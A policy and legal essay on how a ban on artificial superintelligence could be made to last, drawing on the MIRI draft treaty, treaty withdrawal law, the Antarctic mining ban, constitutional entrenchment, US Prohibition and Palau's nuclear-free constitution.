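# Mechanisms for making a ban on advanced AI last

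## What would an AI ban prohibit, and what would wear it down?

An AI ban is a legal prohibition on developing artificial intelligence above a stated level of generality or capability. Narrower systems, such as software that reads medical scans or drives a car, stay legal. The best-known proposals target artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Supporters of a ban fear that an ASI would escape human control and could kill everyone. They doubt that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, before some company or state builds ASI.

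On that view, a ban has to do more than most arms treaties. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and the treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. A single failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence. The ban would also have to hold for as long as the danger lasts, which could be decades.

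### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the Council would track chips and keep the definitions current. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore also press outsiders to comply, first through export controls and sanctions and, at the extreme, through cyber or military attacks on facilities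 developing artificial superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, because inspectors can count it. They also measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

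| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Linked chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

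The upper limit is deliberately below the frontier of 2025, as a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models past the 10²⁴ line. People could go on using those models. Many developers have released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no treaty can recall them. The separate 10²³ limit would stop anyone from using extensive further training to turn an old model into a much better one.

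Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to one a well-funded university lab might own. At full rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stays under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. Splitting a cluster between rooms would not evade the chip limit, because the draft counts chips together if they share a building or a fast network.

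A developer doing a run in the monitored band would disclose its training code, data and estimated total compute, and could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The body could also license larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Compute limits alone would not stop better algorithms from making models more capable at the same scale of training, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that it could work here because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills,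 few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to reach.

### What would wear a ban down

Erosion is the gradual weakening of a ban through technical change, political change or neglect, without any single decision to end it. It has at least four sources.

**Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, so a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year. A new approach to AI that needed few chips could stay under the limit, and it might arrive with little warning.

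**Spread of hardware.** Inspectors can hope to count chips today because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* but warns that smaller, more efficient hardware and better algorithms could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

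**Political turnover.** The governments that sign a ban eventually lose office, and their successors may never have believed in the danger. The successors still inherit the ban's burdens, such as giving up AI products and allowing foreign inspectors into domestic data centres.

**Fading memory.** MIRI names a crisis, a near miss or a groundswell of public support as the events most likely to produce a ban. A ban that worked would then prevent such events. Twenty years later, the officials renewing its budget would know about the original alarm mainly from files. The better the ban worked, the stronger this effect would be, though nobody can measure it for a law that does not exist.

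The technical pressures matter mainly through their effect on breakout time, the time from a decision to violate the ban until the prohibited system exists. Leaving AI chips in operation keeps that time short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other states time to step in. Their proposal leaves the chips running so that people can keep using today's AI, and it relies on verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

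Cheaper hardware and better algorithms shorten breakout time further, even if everyone complies. The shorter it gets, the more reason each government has to fear a secret project elsewhere. Scher and colleagues foresee this fear leading leaders to consider abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves, so the ban could weaken gradually and then collapse suddenly.

Their remedy is to make the thresholds adjustable. The technical body can propose lower ones, and its director can impose urgent changes for thirty days, after which the Council must approve them. But such a limit is harder to sustain than a ban on murder, which works as long as nobody repeals it. People must keep tightening a compute limit, probably for decades, and either the United States or China could block each step.

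### Permanent bans and conditional bans

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change or abandon than an ordinary rule. The MIRI draft includes some entrenchment. Fundamental amendments need consensus in the Council, and a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue ASI. People can still undo an entrenched rule with enough effort. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which a state of affairs is very likely to persist for a very long time whether or not people later want it.

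Both sides of the argument over superintelligence can cite lock-in as a danger. Scher and colleagues fear that a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology, with few means of preventing permanent authoritarian rule. But a ban that no later generation could lift would also be a lock-in. The harm it did would depend on how much good the banned systems would have done, which is hard to learn while they are banned.

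Much depends on whether a ban is meant to be permanent or to last only until something changes. The restrictions in the MIRI draft would lapse once AI development no longer posed a catastrophic danger, for instance after alignment research had a years-long record of success. Other proposals would ban superintelligence with no end date.

Permanent and conditional bans require different measures. Supporters of a permanent ban can make it hard to reverse by dismantling chip factories, letting expertise die out and leaving no procedure for repeal. A conditional ban needs researchers who understand advanced AI well enough to judge when it has become safe, hardware for them to test on, and an institution that governments trust to announce the result. It also has to withstand impatient governments that want to declare AI safe early. The MIRI draft therefore keeps chips in use under supervision,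 allows secure testing of new models, and schedules a review conference every three years. However a conditional ban is drafted, the expertise and hardware that a state preserves for a safe restart would also help it restart illegally sooner.

Calling a ban permanent can also overstate how durable it is. The leading American bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that reversing such a statute would require Congress to act again, but this is true of any federal statute without an expiry date, so "permanent" here means little more than that the bill has no sunset clause.

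### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no ban on superintelligence is in force anywhere, and no group of states has concluded a treaty on one. When the MIRI text appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, under its original title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

The closest thing to a national ban is a pair of companion bills in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the legislation in September (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The legislation combines a permanent ban with a temporary halt. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the permanent part would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring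 or distributing superintelligence, and it calls for international agreements to stop its development abroad.

The temporary part would stop the training and modification of advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling, and the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Annual adjustment is a sensible response to algorithmic progress, but if the secretary can raise the threshold as well as lower it, one who disliked the law could loosen it without a vote. Penalties reach 20 years in prison.

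Both bills remain in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, though with better prospects. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will then take control of both chambers, after a period in which AI legislation largely stalled. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda from the first day.

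President Trump is the obvious obstacle, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Public opinion is also easy to misread. Of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November midterms, voters passed about 33 restrictive ones, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Cheaper electricity might satisfy voters with those complaints.

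Meanwhile, the administration relies on voluntary commitments from companies, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On 30 November he proposed binding rules instead, including mandatory testing, a power to block training when safeguards lag behind capabilities, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve its successors.

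Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His plan would cut China off from chips and from remote access to data centres, whereas the MIRI draft would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres.

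On the same day, OpenAI came somewhat closer to proposing a conditional ban. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes the company's proposal, which no law backs, for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and asked rival developers to make the same commitment.

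The United States and China are discussing AI but have no treaty on it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and hold a meeting by November. The name is misleading because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* reports, from an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The understanding does not limit training, chips or research, and it does not appear in any of the written statements that followed the talks.

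## Can a treaty be made hard to leave or weaken?

A treaty binds a state only because the state agreed to it, and most treaties let the state withdraw. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive, with examples from trade, arms control, human rights and environmental protection. A state can often leave just by giving notice, without anyone's permission. The drafters of an AI ban therefore have to decide how long the ban runs, on what grounds a party may leave, how much notice it must give, and who has to approve changes to the text.

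### The default rules

Where a treaty leaves these points open, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, which forms when states regularly do something because they believe they are obliged to.

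Under the Vienna Convention, a party can leave a treaty only in ways that the treaty or the Convention allows. If the treaty has no exit clause, the default under Article 56 is that no party may leave, unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the departing party must give twelve months' notice. The strictest option is therefore to omit the exit clause. The United Nations Charter has none, which Helfer attributes partly to the withdrawal of Germany, Italy, Japan and several others from the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War.

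The MIRI draft includes an exit clause. Governments asked to give up a strategic technology indefinitely would probably hesitate to sign a treaty they could not leave. A strict treaty with few members would do little good, because treaties bind only the states that consent to them, and any other state could still build what the members had renounced.

The Vienna Convention also lets a party leave, in rare cases, because circumstances have changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. A government might try this argument if a cheap new training method meant that inspectors had to search ordinary offices as well as data centres. Drafters can weaken the argument by writing the expected change into the treaty, since a party would then struggle to claim that it was unforeseen.

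A violation by one party can release the others. Ordinarily the others must agree unanimously before they suspend or end a multilateral treaty for everyone. But under Article 60, if one party's serious violation radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. An AI ban fits this exception well, because a state that learns of a secret superintelligence project elsewhere has lost the protection it joined for. One proven violation could therefore let every other party lawfully suspend the ban, just when its supporters most needed them to keep complying. Drafters may write a different rule into the treaty. The MIRI article on violations lists penalties, including extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions, but it does not address whether the other parties must keep complying in the meantime.

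### Leaving for "extraordinary events"

The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Opponents therefore can't end the ban by letting it expire, but unlimited duration doesn't stop countries from leaving. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also had no end date. The United States left it in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

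Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues took this wording from arms control, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same clause. The withdrawing state alone decides whether the condition is met, and no court or council has to agree. The draft treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is slightly stricter, since the withdrawing state must also send a written statement of the events. That gives critics at home and abroad something to dispute, but the withdrawal would take effect even if the statement were weak.

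The decision to leave a treaty may also fall to a newly elected leader. Helfer observes in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that the executive usually withdraws alone. British judges required parliamentary approval before their government could leave the European Union, and South African judges did the same for the International Criminal Court, but American courts have so far declined to review presidents' unilateral withdrawals. One president who thought a ban was a mistake could therefore end it, even if it had taken years to negotiate and a vote to ratify.

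A notice period is the main check on a decision to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, Miotti's draft six months, and the MIRI draft twelve months, the same as the Outer Space Treaty. During that time, other governments can bargain with the departing state or prepare for its absence. The departing state can also change its mind, because the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice before it takes effect. With a year's notice, an election or a change of ministers might come before the withdrawal is final.

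### The duty to dismantle

The MIRI draft also sets a condition on leaving that Scher and colleagues could not readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. During the twelve-month notice period, the leaving state must cooperate with the technical body and the members of the Executive Council until they can certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after withdrawal. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

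The condition is legally sound because the duty falls due while the state is still a party, and withdrawal does not cancel what a state already owed. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) likewise treats a state as still responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. A government that left the treaty with its data centres running would therefore remain in breach.

Whether the state would comply depends on why it is leaving. A state that has few chips and is tired of inspections might well hand the chips over, but one leaving to build more capable AI would have to destroy the equipment it needs to do so. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice, and they cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but they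 did not stop the programme.

North Korea is arguably an easier case than the United States or China, because it was poor and isolated and the great powers could agree to punish it. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution against themselves. Both also sit on the Executive Council, so each would help oversee the dismantling of the other's data centres. An American president who had just decided to break with China over AI would be unlikely to let Chinese officials in to supervise that work.

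The twelve-month notice period is also long compared with the speed of the hardware. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at full rated speed, would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. Building superintelligence would take far more than that, but a determined government could do a great deal in a year if its clusters stayed on. Article XV requires removal within the twelve months but sets no order or timetable. A duty to shut everything down on the first day would be better, though it would still rely on the leaver to obey. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that would not rely on the leaver, such as switches with which either power could permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

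Harsh exit terms can encourage states to cheat instead of leaving. Helfer points out that a state that leaves openly is following the rules and exposing itself to scrutiny, whereas a state that cheats may do so in secret. Under the MIRI draft, giving notice triggers intrusive inspection, the loss of all significant AI hardware and a reminder that other parties may use force. A government set on building superintelligence would therefore do better to stay in the agreement and hide the project. The duty to dismantle hardware would then apply mostly to states that were not very dangerous. It would still be of some use as a signal, because a state that gave notice and then refused to dismantle its hardware would reveal its intentions.

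### Who can change the text

Weakening a treaty from inside attracts less attention than leaving it, and the rules on amendment are meant to make weakening hard too. Article XIV of the MIRI draft requires consensus in the Executive Council to amend the articles, but it lets the technical body change definitions and methods, including the compute thresholds, unless the Council vetoes the change. Scher and colleagues argue that these rules make the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it.

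Consensus is a weaker safeguard here than it sounds, because the Council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Other parties receive each proposed amendment with an explanation and may recommend their own, but the Council can ignore their recommendations, and an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty may override that rule, as this one would. If the United States and China both lost interest in the ban, they could lawfully remove its restrictions over the objections of every other member. The arrangement protects well against one of them changing its mind but not against both doing so, which might well happen because they would face similar commercial pressures and read the same reassuring research.

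*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, distributes the power differently. An amendment needs the support of a third of the parties to be formally considered, and any single party can then defeat it. Changing a compute threshold is much easier. The agency's director proposes the change to a Council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Governments that wanted a weaker ban would therefore try to raise the thresholds rather than amend the treaty.

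A deeper problem with strict voting rules is that they protect a ban's wording rather than its effect. If algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations left unrevised for five years will permit systems that would have required about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft should slow this weakening, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite them, so a government that wants a weaker ban can get one by vetoing every change.

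Miotti's draft addresses the problem more directly. It prohibits systems above 10²⁴ operations, requires states to regulate those above 10²¹, and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold. Miotti writes in his summary of the treaty that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". In the binding article, however, the parties recognise only that dangerous systems will need less computing power as algorithms improve and that the thresholds "will be updated". They don't commit to lowering them, and if they disagree at a meeting, the limit stays the same. An international agency would eventually take over the adjustments, and it could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. However, the parties commit only to negotiating in good faith about creating that agency.

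The prediction is still worth including in the treaty because it would make it difficult for a party to claim later that algorithmic progress was an unforeseen change. The treaty could go further and automatically cut the limit by two-thirds every year unless the parties agreed to stop, so a government that blocked every decision would get a tighter ban. But someone would have to guess the right rate decades ahead. At two-thirds a year, a limit of 10²⁴ would fall in a little over four years to 10²², where the MIRI draft's approval requirement begins. If progress had slowed by then, the treaty would outlaw harmless work and lose support.

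| | MIRI draft | Companion draft | Miotti's 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute thresholds | Technical body, subject to Council veto | Majority of a 15-member Council | Parties at a yearly conference, later an agency |
| Amending the articles | Consensus of the Council, at first two states | Acceptance by every party | No special procedure |
| Review of the whole treaty | Every three years | Every three years | At least yearly |
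| Notice before leaving | 12 months, with dismantling | 12 months, with dismantling | 6 months, with a statement of reasons |

### Review conferences and reinterpretation

States have mostly adapted rigid treaties by making further agreements rather than amending the text. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they meet every five years and agree by consensus on how to carry it out. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention use similar meetings to add voluntary measures, such as steps to build confidence in one another's compliance. States haven't amended the Outer Space Treaty either, and have negotiated separate treaties when new problems came up.

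The conference in the MIRI draft follows this practice but would meet more often, every three years. All parties may attend, but only the Council can amend the treaty, so the conference would be a place to complain and persuade. It might be more useful for keeping governments from forgetting what the ban is for, since each would have to brief a new group of officials on its purpose before every meeting.

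The same flexibility allows a treaty to weaken without a vote. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. Suppose inspectors from both powers let companies describe some forms of training as ordinary use of an existing model, because the line is hard to draw and the companies are insistent. If no government objected for ten years, lawyers could reasonably argue that the treaty had come to permit such training. Since rules on amendment don't protect against this, governments need to object early and on the record, which requires officials who still care about the treaty.

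### The Antarctic mining ban

The ban on mining in Antarctica is the best example of a ban that its drafters deliberately made hard to lift. The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. Article 25 keeps the prohibition in place unless a binding legal regime on mining is already in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Anyone who proposes at a review conference to change the ban must also propose such a regime.

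This protects the ban in a way that consensus rules alone do not. States that want to mine must first agree among themselves on who may do so and under what rules, and if they fail, the ban continues. An AI treaty could likewise keep its limits in force until the parties have a working system for deciding which more powerful models are safe.

The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains that the mining ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does, and that no automatic review takes place then. The date marks the end of a fifty-year period that began when the Protocol entered into force, which FPS Public Health's *25 years environmental protection Antarctica* dates to 1998. Until 2048, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*, the Protocol can be modified only by unanimous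 agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states that take decisions under the Antarctic Treaty. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change without unanimity, but the requirement for a mining regime still applies.

The Protocol has one exit, which American negotiators insisted on. If a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not entered into force three years later, any party may give notice and leave two years after that. Even if a conference adopted a change at the first opportunity, no state could leave this way before about 2053. No government could start this process alone, because a conference must first adopt the change.

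The Protocol has held so far, but it has faced little pressure. Nobody had to close a working mine, and a new one would be hard to hide. A ban on advanced AI would take products and revenue away from existing companies, and a violator could hide a data centre inside a military base. The mining ban also shows how quickly governments can reverse themselves. In 1988 they finalised an agreement that would have permitted regulated mining. Australia and France then refused to bring it into force, and three years later the same group of states signed a prohibition. That reversal favoured a ban, but another could go the opposite way. The terms of an AI treaty would also probably date faster than the Protocol's. A mine in 2048 will be much the same as a mine in 1991, but what a model trained with 10²⁴ operations can do will probably change over a similar period.

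### A norm that no treaty could override

International law has one category of rule that states cannot leave by giving notice, the peremptory norm. The Vienna Convention defines this as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same rank can modify. Lawyers usually cite the prohibitions of genocide and slavery as examples. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, even if the states concluded it before the norm emerged.

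If a ban on building superintelligence ever became a peremptory norm of international law, a state that withdrew from the ban treaty would still be bound, because leaving a treaty does not affect a state's duties under general international law. A later pact between two powers to build superintelligence together would be void. Any party to a dispute about this could take it to the International Court of Justice, provided the states involved had accepted the dispute procedure in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

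Drafters cannot create a peremptory norm just by declaring one, however. Almost all states would have to accept it, and by then the ban would already be in much less danger. The norm would also have to be simple. "Do not build superintelligence" might qualify one day, but a compute threshold that experts revise every year could not, even though the threshold is the part that inspectors can check. Peremptory status would also make a mistaken prohibition very difficult to undo. Scher and colleagues more modestly suggest that governments explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers could then be prosecuted even if their own government approved of the work, but only if a court could gain custody of them.

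### What leaving has cost other states

States rarely leave treaties. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties in the United Nations Treaty Series from 1945 to 2010, and 572 cases in which a state left while others remained, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. This low rate is only limited encouragement for entrenchment, because many treaties require little beyond what their members already do, so members have little reason to leave. An AI ban would require a great deal, and its burden would grow as the banned technology became cheaper and more useful.

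Exits also tend to come in groups. Only 222 of the 572 were the first from their treaty, and Schmidt cites earlier research showing that one departure makes others more likely. He measured the consequences of leaving by comparing how often members and non-members of the abandoned treaty ratified new agreements with the departing country before and after the exit. Members ratified 7.9% fewer over the following seven years, while non-members showed no similar drop. The drop was larger after prominent withdrawals, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects. When France left a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, for example, the other members reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known of its intentions.

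With an ordinary treaty, a loss of that size might make a government hesitate, but it would matter little to one that believed superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. The loss would be larger if membership were nearly universal, since every potential partner would then be an injured member. A clear text would also increase it, because governments find it easier to act together against a state that has plainly refused to dismantle its clusters than against one that has exploited an ambiguity.

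Good drafting can therefore ensure that a lawful departure is public, slow and somewhat costly. It can also help the ban survive disagreement, if the drafters adopt the Antarctic device and make the thresholds fall automatically. It cannot make a government that has decided to leave switch off its data centres, or detect one that has decided to cheat. Whether a government decides to leave or cheat depends largely on its domestic politics, and a president can often withdraw by letter from a treaty that the legislature took years to approve.

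## Can a constitution protect a technology ban from later majorities?

In most democracies, neither the head of government nor an ordinary majority in the legislature can change the constitution alone. Supporters of an AI ban could therefore write it into the constitution, or at least add a rule that the government needs a large majority to leave a ban treaty. Countries have already written constitutional bans on alcohol, nuclear power, nuclear weapons, human cloning and, in Japan, armed forces, and some of these bans still work as their drafters intended.

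### How constitutions entrench

Constitutions usually protect their provisions by requiring more than a simple majority to change them. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states (38 of 50), so thirteen states can block one. Japan requires two-thirds of all members of each house and then a majority in a referendum. Switzerland also holds a referendum, but a simple majority of voters is enough if most cantons agree, and the Swiss amend their constitution often. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018), a health-law centre at Harvard, mentions a right to musical education and a ban on minarets among the amendments.

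A constitutional amendment would be much harder to repeal than an ordinary statute, which is what the American bills to ban superintelligence would create. An amendment would not need the president's signature, but it would need two-thirds of each chamber, the same majority that can override a veto, and then ratification by 38 states. It is therefore not an easy way to bypass a president who opposes a ban.

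Some constitutions put certain subjects beyond amendment. Under Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949, no majority may abolish the federal system or alter the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters had seen the Weimar Republic give way to a dictatorship and wanted to prevent a repeat. Such clauses have become common. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports them in 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. In some countries, including India, Turkey and Brazil, courts can strike down an amendment that violates such a clause.

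Roznai argues that an unamendable clause can defeat a later amendment because the two don't have the same rank. He distinguishes the people's power to make a constitution, which he calls the primary constituent power, from the power to amend it, which the people delegate to a parliament or some other body. Like a trustee, the amending body has to obey the terms it was given. An unamendable clause therefore binds parliament but cannot bind a people making a new constitution. Under Article 146, for example, the German Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a replacement.

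On Roznai's account, an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, just as a trustee cannot add terms to the trust that bind the next trustee. Almost any country that wanted a constitutional AI ban would add it by amendment, so a later amendment could remove it, even if the ban was written as unamendable. Only a country writing a new constitution could prevent its parliament from removing the ban, and few would replace their constitution because of AI.

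In 1861, Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, an example of how people sometimes want to entrench terrible things. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Roznai argues that even if the Corwin Amendment had been ratified, a later amendment could have undone it.

Most unamendable clauses also don't protect themselves, so parliament can delete the clause first and then change whatever it protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution put collective ownership of the means of production beyond amendment, but in 1989 the Portuguese amended that clause and dropped the principle. Nobody asked a court to review the change. Roznai thinks judges should treat such manoeuvres as "fraud upon the constitution", but he adds that a clever drafter would make the clause protect itself.

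### How long constitutions last

A clause may not survive if the constitution that contains it falls. Roznai recounts that the French constitution of 1791 was to be unamendable for ten years. The monarchy it established fell in 1792.

The best evidence on how long constitutions usually last comes from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, who found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. Their data, described in University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007), cover some 760 constitutions from around the world since the American one took effect in 1789. The average lifespan as of 2007 was 16 years, with about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. The researchers recorded when each constitution began and ended, then estimated the hazard, which I-CONnect's *Are constitutions like marriage* (2009) explains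 as the probability that a constitution ends at a given age if it has survived until then. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they point to wars, other crises, and ambitious leaders who want to escape constitutional limits as factors that raise this risk.

If constitutions faced the same risk of ending every year, a median lifespan of nineteen years would mean that about one in six lasted fifty years. The real risk is higher for young constitutions, so an AI ban in an old one should be safer than this suggests. The American constitution is the extreme example of an old one. A ban can also survive the replacement of its constitution if the drafters copy it into the new one.

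Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, presumably because people who can change a document have less reason to discard it. A clause on AI would rarely be enough reason to discard a constitution, but it would add a reason for a government that had other complaints and believed its rivals were close to superintelligence.

### Prohibition: repeal by the proper procedure

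The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors". Enough states had ratified it by 16 January 1919 for it to take effect a year later, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Thirteen states could have blocked repeal. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of the amendment's sponsors, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

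Congress proposed repealing Prohibition on 20 February 1933, and the thirty-sixth state ratified the Twenty-first Amendment on 5 December that year. Congress had sent the amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, as the Constitution allows, because it expected the legislatures to be friendlier to Prohibition. The US amendment procedure is one of the world's more demanding, with a supermajority required at each stage, but it delayed a determined public by less than ten months once Congress acted.

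Congress had already weakened the ban before the Eighteenth Amendment was repealed. The amendment did not define "intoxicating", and the Volstead Act of 1919 set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 Congress passed another ordinary law that allowed 3.2% beer, and brewers were selling it in April, eight months before repeal. States could also undermine Prohibition by not enforcing it. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left enforcement to a small federal force.

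An amendment banning superintelligence would probably have the same weakness. Its drafters would hesitate to put a limit such as 10²⁴ operations in the text, because lowering the limit as algorithms improved would take another amendment. If they left the limit to Congress, a simple majority could raise it.

The comparison with alcohol is too pessimistic in one respect. Prohibition took away something that millions of people enjoyed, and by 1933 the government badly wanted the tax revenue. Nobody has ever used a superintelligence, so a ban on it ought to be easier to keep, at least until some other country seemed to be building one.

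### Palau: changing the amendment rule

Palau, a group of islands in the western Pacific, was a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States when it wrote its constitution. Article XIII forbids anyone to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants or their waste there unless three-quarters of the votes in a referendum approve. Article II sets the same requirement for any treaty that would allow such weapons. The United States wanted the right to bring in ships that were nuclear-powered or might carry nuclear weapons. It offered Palau a Compact of Free Association worth about $460 million over fifteen years (Slocum, 1990, *The Last Trusteeship*), or roughly $30,000 for each of its 15,000 or so people.

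| Date | What Palauans voted on | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | Constitution with the 75% rule | 92% |
| October 1979 | Revised text letting American nuclear ships through | 31% |
| July 1980 | Original text again | 78% |
| February 1983 | The Compact, and a separate nuclear question | 62% and 53% |
| September 1984 | The Compact | 67% |
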